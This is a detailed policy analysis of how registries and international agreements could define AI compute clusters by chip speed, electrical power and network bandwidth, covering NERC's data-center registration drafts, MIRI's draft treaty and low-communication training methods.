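Chips in storage are a harder case. A company may keep accelerators in a warehouse as spares, for resale, or because a new building is still waiting for its grid connection. Executive Order 14110 covered only machines connected by a network, so stored chips didn't count, but they would count under a rule based on purchases. If cloud company X had 20,000 accelerators running in building A and another 20,000 in a warehouse, it would have 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s installed but own 10^20 FLOP/s in total.

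There is a case for counting stored chips, because a company with a finished hall and enough power could turn a warehouse of chips into a cluster fairly quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored facility, so storing chips would not exempt them from tracking. Following every chip is a lot to ask of a registry, and if stored chips counted in full, distributors would have to register their warehouses as data centers. A reasonable compromise is to have owners report stored chips separately, and to add them to a site's total when they arrive there.

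### Thresholds in proposed international agreements

Some researchers want countries to agree on limits to AI development, and most of their thresholds for computing speed are far below 10^20. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, three of which, all from 2025, include a threshold for speed or chip count. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would require a license. The third, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring.

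The table below combines their figures with those of Executive Order 14110. The last two columns show the total computation in a training run that triggers the same duty or ban, and how long a cluster at the speed threshold would take to reach that total at peak speed.

| Proposal and measure | Speed threshold (FLOP/s) | H100s (dense 16-bit) | Training total (FLOP) | Time at full peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
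| Scher, monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^22 | 7 days |
| Miotti, license | 10^17 | 101 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, license | 10^18 | 1,010 | 10^25 | 116 days |
| Miotti, ban | 10^19 | 10,100 | 10^27 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 | 101,000 | 10^27 | 116 days |
| Executive Order 14110, report | 10^20 | 101,000 | 10^26 | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100s, and the speed in the table is converted from that number. Koopmanschap and Barten list no precision for the other thresholds, so the number of H100s would be half as high if the speeds were measured at 8 bits.

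These thresholds are lower than the US one partly because some drafters worry about smaller training runs, and partly because some thresholds assume a longer training time. Scher and colleagues want to monitor training runs of 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the total in the executive order. Their hardware threshold is lower by nearly the same factor, so a cluster at that threshold would need about as long to reach the training total as a cluster at the US threshold. Aguirre's speed threshold for a license is a hundredth of the US one. A factor of ten comes from the lower training total, and another factor of ten from the longer time a cluster at the threshold would need to reach it. For Miotti and colleagues, the longer time accounts for a factor of a hundred.

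The extra time matters because these agreements are meant to prevent certain training runs, while the executive order only required companies to report them. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. A developer willing to break a ban won't report the training run, so inspectors must rely on controlling the hardware. If an unlicensed cluster needs years to train a forbidden model, inspectors have more time to find it. The US government could accept a cluster that finishes in 12 days, since the developer had a separate duty to report the model.

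A registry that bans nothing has less reason to set its threshold as low as 10^17. But such numbers now appear in a rule as well as in proposals. The November rule's figure, 7.5 × 10^17, lies between the two license thresholds.

Low thresholds are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW and need large cooling equipment that stands out on a building of that size. One hundred fit into a 12-meter shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. They cite a test in which software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. It was a single test with few small sites, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. If the result holds, satellites could help enforce a threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, at least against operators who don't try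 to hide. At 10^17, the authority would depend almost entirely on sales records and informants.

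## Can electrical power be the trigger?

Electrical power is a good trigger for finding large data centers early and for checking whether a registry has missed any. But it is only a rough guide to how much computing a site can do, and it doesn't show whether that computing is for AI. The US rules closest to taking effect use megawatts anyway, because their drafters are mainly concerned with the power grid.

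### Five ways to measure one building

A threshold of "50 megawatts" can refer to at least five different quantities. The table shows them for a fourth hypothetical building, D, whose developer hopes to expand it later.

| Measure | What it means | Building D | At least 50 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested grid capacity | The most power the developer has asked the utility to supply | 80 MW | Yes |
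| Connected load | The most power the installed equipment could draw at one time | 60 MW | Yes |
| Peak demand | The highest draw on the meter so far | 48 MW | No |
| IT load | The part of that peak used by servers, storage and network equipment | 40 MW | No |
| Average use | A year's electricity divided by the hours in a year | 36 MW | No |

All five figures can be correct on the same day, so the developer could honestly claim to be above the threshold or below it.

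Requested capacity is the earliest figure available, but it is often too high. Developers ask for room to grow, and some take the same project to several utilities to see which can connect it first. A registry based on requests alone would therefore list some data centers that are never built. Texas's 2025 law on large electricity customers requires applicants to disclose whether they have a substantially similar request pending elsewhere in the state.

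Connected load depends on how the rule treats spare equipment. Data centers install more cooling units than they need, and many supply each server through two separate circuits, either of which could carry the server's whole load. Adding up the ratings of all the equipment could therefore give a figure far above what the site could use. The words "at one time" in the table prevent this, and a rule should include similar wording.

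Peak demand comes from the utility's meter. Utilities usually bill large customers for their highest average draw over 15 or 30 minutes. Training can make a site's draw swing within seconds, because thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together for data, and the billing figure smooths out these swings. This smoothing matters little for a registry, as long as the rule specifies the interval and how many months to look back. A bigger problem is that a new building has no past demand to measure, and the record for a half-empty one is misleadingly low.

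IT load is the closest of the five to computing capacity, but the utility usually can't measure it. The utility's meter is where power enters the site, so it records the power used for cooling as well as for the servers. An authority would have to trust the operator's own meters or estimate the IT load from the PUE. For building D's peak of 48 MW, a PUE of 1.1 would imply an IT load of 44 MW, and a PUE of 1.5 would imply 32 MW.

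Average power use is the right measure for environmental reports. Building D's average of 36 MW, for example, adds up to about 315 gigawatt-hours a year. But average use is a poor measure of capacity, since a site that handles chatbot requests mostly during the day could have a much lower average than a training site with the same chips.

Connected load seems the best of the five measures for a registry. It doesn't fall when the operator uses less power for a month, and inspectors can check it against the equipment in the building. Requested capacity could still give early warning of a planned site.

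### What makes power easy to check

A developer has to apply for a large grid connection years ahead, because the utility must study whether the grid can carry the load and the site may need new lines or a new substation.

The utility also needs accurate measurements for its own billing and to keep its equipment from overloading. An authority can compare an operator's registration with the utility's records, which it can't do with a claim about FLOP/s. A 50 MW site is also hard to hide because it needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite test in which software found every data center above 10 MW.

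Setting the threshold in megawatts also avoids the disputes over precision and sparsity that make peak speed hard to define. The authority doesn't need a conversion table for different chips, and it can apply the threshold even to a chip that Google or Amazon has designed for its own use and never described publicly.

### What megawatts miss

An AI cluster can draw as much power as a cryptocurrency mine or a building full of ordinary web servers, so a regulator can't identify one from its power alone. Even grid planners need to know more than how many megawatts a site uses. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes draft standards that would require owners to tell planners how much of their equipment is IT equipment and what they expect to use it for, and to update this information at least every 13 months.

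The rule has a second gap if it counts only power from the grid. Suppose building D gets 30 MW from gas turbines on its own land. The utility's meter would never show more than 18 MW, although the building uses 48 MW at its peak. A rule based on connected load would count the whole site.

NERC's August draft uses connected load, but it applies only to sites that draw power from the grid. A data center that ran entirely on its own turbines would be exempt at any size. That is reasonable for a grid rule, since an isolated site can't disturb the grid. But its chips can train a model just as well as any others, so an AI registry should count power from every source. Off-grid sites have no utility meter for the authority to check against, so it would need something else, such as records of fuel purchases.

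Sites can also do more computing each year under a fixed threshold in megawatts, because newer chips do more per watt. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s at dense 16-bit precision takes 101,000 H100s, which would need about 160 MW at a PUE of 1.25. With the newer accelerators in buildings A to C, 90 MW is enough.

### The same chip at different power limits

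Megawatts don't determine computing speed even when every site uses the same chip. Operators can set a power limit on each accelerator, and the last few hundred watts add little speed. In a 2026 study of a cluster on the scale of 100 MW, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts per GPU cut power by 16.7 percent and performance by only 5 percent.

The saving is smaller for a whole building, because the other equipment keeps drawing power. Suppose building A's 20,000 accelerators initially draw 1,200 watts each. They use 24 MW of the 36 MW IT load, and processors, memory and network equipment use the other 12 MW. Reducing each accelerator to 1,000 watts lowers the IT load to 32 MW. If cooling power falls in proportion, the site load drops from 45 to 40 MW, or 11 percent.

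The operator could instead use the freed power to run more accelerators. Each accelerator now needs 1.6 kW of IT load, including its share of the other equipment, so 36 MW can supply 22,500 of them. The building's specified peak would rise by 12.5 percent to 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its delivered speed would rise by about 7 percent, assuming the larger cluster loses no extra time to communication.

This matters most for sites just above a threshold. The operator of a 55 MW site built like building A could lower its power limits, reducing peak demand to about 49 MW and removing the site from a registry that covers peak demand above 50 MW. The site would lose about 5 percent of its speed, and the operator could raise the limits again at any time. A rule can prevent this by using connected load and ignoring limits that the operator can change in software, just as a rule based on computing speed should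 use the manufacturer's specification.

The error from power limits is small compared with the difference between chip generations. An authority that knew which chips a site used could still estimate its computing speed reasonably well from its power. Without that information, the estimate for a 90 MW site with a PUE of 1.25 could range from 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, if the site used H100s, to 10^20 FLOP/s.

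### How NERC came to register data centers

NERC's plan is the most advanced US effort to register data centers based on their size. It began with an incident in July 2024, when a faulty line in Northern Virginia caused several voltage dips in quick succession. About 1,500 MW of data center load switched to backup power almost simultaneously, and much of it stayed there until staff reconnected it by hand.

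The data centers were protecting their servers, as they were designed to do. But when so much demand disappears at once, power plants produce more than customers use, and voltage and frequency rise. Grid operators plan for the loss of a large power plant, but they had less experience with losing a similar amount of demand.

Similar incidents have happened elsewhere since. MRO's *Responses Due This Week on NERC Alert Related to Large Load Interconnection* (2026), a notice from one of NERC's regional bodies, mentions several events, mostly in 2024 and 2025, in which the grid unexpectedly lost more than 1,000 MW of large loads. NERC published a review of the data center incident in January 2025 and one about cryptocurrency mines a year later. FERC cites both reviews.

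NERC set up a task force in October 2024 and sent the industry an alert in September 2025, according to a timeline from NARUC (2026), the association of US state utility regulators. The alert, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations*, covered large loads in general, including factories, arc furnaces and plants that make hydrogen. Industry responses to the alert suggested widespread problems in connecting these customers. NERC's later proposals apply only to computing.

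An alert can recommend action but can't compel it. NERC can enforce its reliability standards only against companies in its registry, which had no category for data centers. In March 2026, a working group's paper on gaps in the existing rules recommended creating one.

#### The April draft

NERC published its first draft on April 1, 2026. According to ERCOT's *NERC Update* (2026), a "computational load entity" would have had to register if it met three conditions:

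- it contributed to a total connected load capability of at least 20 MW
- it connected to the grid at a single point, at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more
- it hosted at least 1 MW of computational load, meaning demand from IT equipment such as servers, storage and network hardware

The voltage condition concerns the grid rather than computing. High-voltage lines form the backbone of the grid, so a disturbance there can spread further than one on a neighborhood line. The 1 MW condition was meant to exclude customers with trivial amounts of computing equipment, but it was so low that a 25 MW factory with a 1 MW server room would have met it.

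The single-connection-point condition created a loophole. A 36 MW data center with two separate 18 MW connections might not have had to register, even though a voltage dip could disconnect both halves at once.

Registration with NERC also requires more than giving an address and a size, because it subjects a company to binding standards. The law firm Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warned developers about the compliance burden and a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC. Companies in the 20 to 50 MW range therefore have a much stronger reason to object to NERC registration than to a simple registry.

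#### The July order and the July 22 event

In March, NERC told FERC that it intended to file its rules by the end of 2026. On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards by December 31, and it expected the registration criteria by the same date. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. FERC cited unprecedented growth in demand from data centers and said the problem called for more certainty than voluntary timelines could provide.

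Six days later, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected, and PJM's demand dropped by 3,800 MW. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reported that this was the largest such event in PJM's history. It was more than twice the size of the 2024 incident in the same region.

The event happened too late to have prompted FERC's order, but it made the next stage of the work more urgent. Engineers advising NERC were already drafting a request for "ride-through" standards, which would require data centers to stay connected during brief disturbances. The first set of standards covers planning, communication and recording equipment, so registering the Virginia data centers under it would not by itself have kept them online.

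#### The August revision

NERC published a second draft on August 19, in response to comments on the first. It raised the size threshold from 20 to 50 MW and the voltage threshold from 60 to 100 kV. It also replaced the 1 MW condition with a requirement that the site "primarily contains" IT infrastructure used for software services, AI, cryptocurrency mining or other data center work.

The word "primarily" excludes a factory with a server room, but it is less precise than a number. For a building that is half laboratory and half data hall, the classification could depend on whether one compares floor space, power or equipment value. MISO's minimum of 25 MW of IT load avoids this ambiguity but requires measuring the IT load.

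The revision also closed the loophole for sites with several connections. According to Brinckman, the threshold applies to "total connected Load" supplied "from one or more points of connection", so a 60 MW site can't avoid it by using two 30 MW connections. NERC also split the single category of "computational load entity" into owners and operators.

NERC estimated that the new threshold would still cover most data center load. The increase mainly exempts smaller companies, and keeping the threshold at 20 MW would have been reasonable for a registry that recorded only each data center's address and size.

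#### The ballot and the filing

NERC's members and other industry voters had to approve the reliability standards in a ballot. The registration criteria are instead part of NERC's Rules of Procedure, for which NERC took public comments until September 18.

The first ballots took place in September. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the standards had passed the final ballot and gone to NERC's board by October 15. The thresholds were still 50 MW and 100 kV, according to Walton. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, at least a month before the deadline.

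NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says that registration under the new categories will start only after federal approval, and that NERC has a process for exceptions. A data center above 50 MW therefore doesn't have to register under them yet, and FERC could still send the proposal back.

### Other power thresholds

Texas adopted its 75 MW threshold before NERC had proposed one. The state's utility commission approved it for the ERCOT grid in May 2025, and a state law, Senate Bill 6, confirmed it the following month. The threshold has no voltage condition. It covers every industry, which suits its purpose because an 80 MW steel mill needs as much new grid equipment as an 80 MW AI data center.

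MISO's separate class for computational loads would let it apply certain requirements only to data centers, as Howland reported.

The next table applies four of these tests to hypothetical sites. Each site has one connection at 138 kV, and all measures of its total load give the same value.

| Site | NERC, April | NERC, August | Texas | MISO, computational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center: 30 MW, of which 24 MW is IT load | Yes | No | No | No |
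| AI data center: 60 MW, of which 48 MW is IT load | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Factory: 60 MW, of which 2 MW is IT load | Yes | No | No | No |
| Factory: 80 MW, of which 30 MW is IT load | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for an AI registry because NERC's August test excludes a server hall with 30 MW of IT load, which could hold about 17,000 of the accelerators in the example. If the site is the whole factory, it doesn't primarily contain IT equipment, and if it is only the server hall, it is too small.

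Outside grid regulation, the choice of measure varies even more. The 50 MW threshold in H.R. 9183, the House bill introduced by Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, applies to "peak load or rated capacity", so either measure is enough to trigger it. Building D, with a peak of 48 MW, would have to report if the 60 MW its equipment can draw counts as its rated capacity.

The European Union has a far lower threshold. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 implementing regulation, data centers must report their energy performance if their installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is about 280 accelerators at building A's 1.8 kilowatts of IT load per accelerator. The duty covers ordinary data centers too, because the EU wants to measure the whole industry's energy and water use. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

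The July 2025 executive order on permits covers only data centers that need more than 100 MW of *new* load for AI work. A new 101 MW site would meet this definition, but an old data center that converted 150 MW of existing capacity to AI would not. The definition makes sense for an order about construction permits, but a registry that used it would leave out some of the largest AI sites.

The order also gives developers the opposite incentive from a registry. Meeting the definition can lead to faster permits, so a developer planning 95 MW has a reason to describe the project as slightly larger. Under a duty to register, a developer whose project was just above the threshold would have a reason to understate its size. A registry that used the order's definition may therefore need much stricter measurement.

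| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Power that counts | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duty | At least 500 kW | Installed IT equipment | Energy efficiency |
| NERC, August draft | At least 50 MW | Total connected load | Grid reliability |
| MISO proposal | Above 50 MW, with at least 25 MW of IT load | Total load and IT load | Grid reliability |
| H.R. 9183 | Above 50 MW | Peak load or rated capacity | Environmental reporting |
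| Texas | At least 75 MW | Demand of any large customer | Grid connections |
| Executive order of July 2025 | Above 100 MW | New load for AI | Faster permits |

Thresholds of 50 MW and above are too high to find places where someone could train a dangerous model, and none of these rules is meant to do that. Building A, at 45 MW, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. A site built like it would have to be limited to about 7 MW for the same run to take a year. Satellite searches don't work reliably for sites that small, so the authority would depend more on utilities' records to find them.

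## Can network bandwidth show where one cluster ends?

A threshold in FLOP/s or megawatts applies to a cluster or site, so someone first has to decide where that cluster or site ends. Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 draft regulation both relied partly on bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. The order used a figure of 100 Gbit/s and the draft regulation used 300 Gbit/s. A fast link between two groups of machines is good evidence that they could train a model together, but a slow link is much weaker evidence that they couldn't.

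### The layers of an AI network

| Layer | What the links connect | Typical speed today |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack | Accelerators that work on the same calculation | Thousands of Gbit/s per accelerator |
| Across a hall | Servers and racks | Up to 800 Gbit/s per network card |
| Between buildings | Halls on one campus or in one region | 400 or 800 Gbit/s per optical channel, with dozens of channels on a pair of fibers |
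| To the outside | Users and other networks | 100 or 400 Gbit/s per port at a data center, rarely above 10 in a home |

Engineers usually quote the speed inside a rack in gigabytes per second, and one gigabyte is eight gigabits. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts this speed at hundreds of gigabytes per second for each accelerator. This fastest layer can extend beyond one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 uses such a layer to join 384 accelerators, according to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026).

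Distance also adds delay. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks on which OpenAI and Microsoft train their largest models. A tiny message took about 5 microseconds between machines on the same switch and 6.5 microseconds between those on different switches. The 3 km of fiber between buildings A and C would add about 15 microseconds each way.

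### Why conventional training needs fast links

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so developers spread each copy over many. Meta used 128 accelerators per copy for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Groups of eight shared the calculations for each layer of the model. Xu and colleagues calculate that when such a group combines its partial results for 8,192 tokens (pieces of text), each accelerator sends about 470 megabytes. Sending that much in 2 milliseconds requires 235 gigabytes per second, more than twice what an 800 Gbit/s network card can carry. The group repeats the exchange in each of the model's 126 layers, so developers try to keep the exchange inside a server or rack.

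Developers also run many copies of the model at once. Each copy processes different text and computes a correction to every parameter. The copies must average their corrections before the next step can begin. At 2 bytes each, corrections for 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes.

Suppose cloud company X trains this model in buildings A and C together, and each building processes 16 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each building does 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^6 = 3.9 × 10^19 operations per step. At 40 percent of peak, that takes about 2 seconds. Each building averages the corrections from its own copies, then sends the resulting 810 gigabytes to the other building and receives the same amount back.

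| Total bandwidth between A and C, each way | Time to exchange 810 gigabytes | Training speed, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 260 seconds | Under 1% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 65 seconds | 3% |
| 300 Gbit/s | 22 seconds | 9% |
| 800 Gbit/s | 8 seconds | 24% |
| 4,000 Gbit/s | 1.6 seconds | 100% |

The last column is based on the generous assumption that the machines can calculate and exchange data at the same time. Even so, running at full speed requires about 3,300 Gbit/s, far more than either of the US figures.

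The size of the model doesn't affect this result:

bandwidth needed = (16 bits × parameters) ÷ (6 × parameters × tokens per step ÷ delivered FLOP/s)

The bandwidth needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model has more corrections to exchange but also takes proportionally longer to calculate them. A faster building needs a faster link, while processing more tokens per step reduces the bandwidth needed. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which shortens the calculation but not the exchange. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token needs ten times the bandwidth of one that uses them all.

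*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that delay alone ties frontier training to one site. If a round trip may take at most 1 millisecond, the cluster must fit within a radius of about 50 km, however much bandwidth it has. This argument is sound for the eight accelerators that share a layer, since they would wait hundreds of times per step, but not for the exchange of corrections, where a millisecond hardly matters in a step of 2 seconds. Developers also have training methods that need far less bandwidth.

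### "Transitively connected" as a graph

Both US texts define a cluster as machines "transitively connected" by links above a certain speed. In graph terms, each machine or switch is a point, and only links above that speed count as lines between points. Two machines belong to the same cluster if a path of lines connects them.

The table applies this rule to the three buildings, assuming that every building has a fast internal network, that only links above 100 Gbit/s count, and that the threshold is "at least 10^20 FLOP/s".

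| Links between the buildings | Clusters | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None above 100 Gbit/s | A, B and C separately | 5 × 10^19 each | No |
| One 400 Gbit/s link between A and C | A with C; B alone | 10^20; 5 × 10^19 | A with C |
| The same link, plus 400 Gbit/s links from A and B to the landlord's switch | A, B and C together | 1.5 × 10^20 | All three |
| Forty 100 Gbit/s links between A and C | A, B and C separately | 5 × 10^19 each | No |

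The rule merges A and C if a single 400 Gbit/s link connects them, although conventional training over that link would run at only 12 percent of full speed. It
 keeps them separate if they are connected by forty 100 Gbit/s links, which together carry 4,000 Gbit/s, enough for full speed. The rule gets both cases wrong because it tests each link separately, while training speed depends on total bandwidth.

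When the landlord's switch is part of the graph, Y's chips in building B are in the same cluster as X's chips in building C, 3 km away, even if the switch only connects both tenants to the internet. Lowering the bandwidth figure makes such accidental mergers more common. Cloud companies' long-distance networks and the exchanges where they meet also use links of several hundred Gbit/s, so a path in the graph can continue from one company's network into another's. The order's single-datacenter condition, which the 2024 draft dropped, would have stopped the path at the edge of the site.

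A rule could avoid many of these mergers by counting only links between accelerator networks, which would exclude the landlord's switch. Operators often keep accelerator networks separate from the networks that serve users, partly because other traffic can slow training.

Bandwidth doesn't show where one cluster ends if two tenants rent parts of the same accelerator network. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* that Nvidia's network kept different tenants' workloads almost perfectly isolated from each other. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that separate jobs can share a training cluster without slowing one another. A cloud company can later assign the whole network to one customer, so it makes sense to count all the machines it controls on that network as one cluster. If two tenants each own their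 machines and share only the switches, bandwidth can't show whether those machines form one cluster, so the rule has to consider who controls the chips.

### Per port, per machine or in total?

Raising the figure causes the opposite problem, and current network designs make it worse. Araujo and colleagues describe machines with four network cards of 800 Gbit/s each. Each card has four ports of 200 Gbit/s in some clusters and eight ports of 100 Gbit/s in others, and each of a card's ports connects to a separate parallel network. With eight such networks, OpenAI can connect about 131,000 accelerators using only two layers of switches, while a conventional design would need three or four.

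| How the rule measures bandwidth | Four ports per card | Eight ports per card | Over 100 Gbit/s? | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per port | 200 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | Only with four ports | Neither |
| Per card | 800 Gbit/s | 800 Gbit/s | Both | Both |
| Per machine | 3,200 Gbit/s | 3,200 Gbit/s | Both | Both |

Neither US text specifies which measure applies. If the 2024 draft applied to single ports, the hall network in both designs would not have counted, leaving only the links inside the racks. Araujo and colleagues report a training job on 75,000 accelerators. With 72 accelerators in each rack, that job would have run on more than 1,000 "clusters", each far below 10^20 FLOP/s.

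Measuring bandwidth per machine solves this problem inside a hall. Between buildings, the rule should use the total capacity of all links connecting them. Engineers already use a similar measure, bisection bandwidth, which van Berkel describes as the data a network can carry per second when half its machines send to the other half.

The rule also has to distinguish installed from usable capacity. Suppose 32 cards of 800 Gbit/s connect to a switch that has only eight 800 Gbit/s links to the rest of the hall. Each card's installed capacity is 800 Gbit/s, but if all 32 send data out of the group at once, each can use only 200 Gbit/s. The gap is small in a well-built training network. Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 Gbit/s between two machines with 800 Gbit/s cards.

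Installed capacity is the better choice for a registry because an operator can't lower it by changing a software setting, as with specified peak speed. But "installed" should refer to the equipment at the ends of a fiber, not the fiber itself, which could carry far more with better equipment. Otherwise an unused cable between two buildings might count as tens of thousands of Gbit/s.

### The cluster definition in MIRI's draft agreement

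The most detailed definition of a cluster comes from a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require countries to declare every "covered chip cluster" and open it to monitoring. The term covers any set of AI chips or networked cluster that exceeds either of two limits:

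- computing capacity of 16 H100-equivalents, which is 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 253,184
- accelerator memory of 1,280 gigabytes, as much as 16 H100s have

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the total bandwidth between separate machines is above 25 Gbit/s
- a network connects them "to perform workloads together"

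Examples in the text include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. Since being in the same place is enough, 17 H100s in boxes would also count.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s to match their limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, that many chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, above which training would be illegal. Few individuals own 16 H100s, because that many cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, though the researchers say it may have to fall to eight.

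The 25 Gbit/s threshold is meant to separate data centers from everyone else. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), it is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. Ordinary people would therefore not break the rule by accident, and an evader would have to train over connections that developers usually consider too slow.

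The memory limit is a later addition. A MIRI researcher simulated training across many small groups of chips, each below 16 H100-equivalents, and found it more feasible than was assumed in the agreement. Such training was already illegal under the third condition, but an operator caught with one small group could deny that it worked with any others. The computing limit alone would allow a group of 106 Nvidia H20s, which are slow but have a lot of memory, while the memory limit allows only 13. MIRI estimates that adding the memory limit nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many groups. An earlier text of the treaty, *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, lacks the memory limit, so drafters who want to copy the definition should check which version they have.

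The agreement defines the bandwidth condition as the "sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis" without specifying which hosts to include. Thirty machines with home connections of 1 Gbit/s each might exceed 25 Gbit/s if the sum covers the whole group, but not if it covers each pair separately. MIRI's worry about slow, scattered groups suggests the pairwise reading.

A registry with a high threshold shouldn't copy the 25 Gbit/s cutoff from MIRI's agreement. Buildings A, B and C each have about 50,000 H100-equivalents, so the agreement covers each one on its own, and joining them changes little. At a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, joining them determines whether they must register. Almost every large data center has outside connections faster than 25 Gbit/s, so the rule could count unrelated sites as one cluster.

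### A better aggregation rule than trigger

Bandwidth is a poor trigger for registration because it doesn't indicate a cluster's size. Two servers in a university lab can have the same 800 Gbit/s network cards as a cluster of 75,000 accelerators.

Bandwidth is useful as an aggregation rule between buildings. Inside one building, a registry can add up all the accelerators that one company controls, however they are linked, since the company could rewire them. For separate buildings, the rule could add two together if the links between their accelerator networks have a total installed capacity above, say, 1,000 Gbit/s. At that capacity, conventional training across A and C would reach about 30 percent of full speed. The right threshold depends on the buildings' computing speed, so it would need regular revision.

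The rule should also count any sites that a company uses for the same training run as one cluster, as MIRI's third condition does. Without that condition, X could keep the link between A and C at 900 Gbit/s, switch to a training method that needs less bandwidth, and register neither building. Enforcing this condition is harder than checking a link, because inspectors would need records of what the machines did.

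## What if one training run uses several sites?

When a large company trains a model at several sites, each site is usually big enough to exceed a registration threshold on its own. A registry based on single sites would list them all but not show that they are used for the same training run. Training spread over many smaller sites is harder to deal with, because every site might fall below the threshold. The largest public runs of that kind are still thousands of times smaller than frontier runs.

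### Large sites linked by fast fiber

Companies link sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governing such training, expects power limits to keep pushing developers toward it. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some locations could readily support a gigawatt but that 5 GW would "take some work", according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

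The same analysis reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft announced the most ambitious link in November 2025, joining large data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta that GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company added 120,000 fiber miles in a year, a unit that normally counts each strand in a cable separately. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs as saying "it’s a network of sites supporting that one job". TechInformed lists OpenAI among the network's users, but that doesn't prove any single OpenAI run has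 used both sites.

Epoch AI also calculated whether this approach could work at 10 GW, with 23 sites on 4,800 km of fiber. The sites would process a batch of text in about 5 seconds, then have a quarter of a second to exchange their corrections to the model. Light travels that distance through fiber in 24 milliseconds. Because the hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 million Gbit/s. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion that the data centers would cost without their chips.

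Fiber is therefore not the main obstacle. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one, because a network adds points of failure, requires permits in several states, and might not carry enough data for a future training method. Above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects networks of sites that each draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

### How low-communication training works

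The other approach reduces the need for fast links. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, whose name stands for "distributed low-communication". It works in rounds:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, for example 100.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
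4. The sites average these changes.
5. A formula called the outer optimizer uses the average to update the model from the start of the round. Every site receives the result, and the next round begins.

For each parameter, the average in step 4 is:

average change = sum over all sites of (old value − site's new value) ÷ number of sites

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses momentum, so it also takes earlier rounds into account. If those rounds moved the parameter in the same direction, the optimizer might set it to 0.90 instead. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

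A site that exchanges updates every 100 steps instead of after each one sends a hundredth as much data in total, but it still sends each update all at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Developers also compress the updates. In the 2026 paper, cutting them from 16 bits per number to 4 did not noticeably worsen the models, but cutting them to 2 made the models unacceptably worse.

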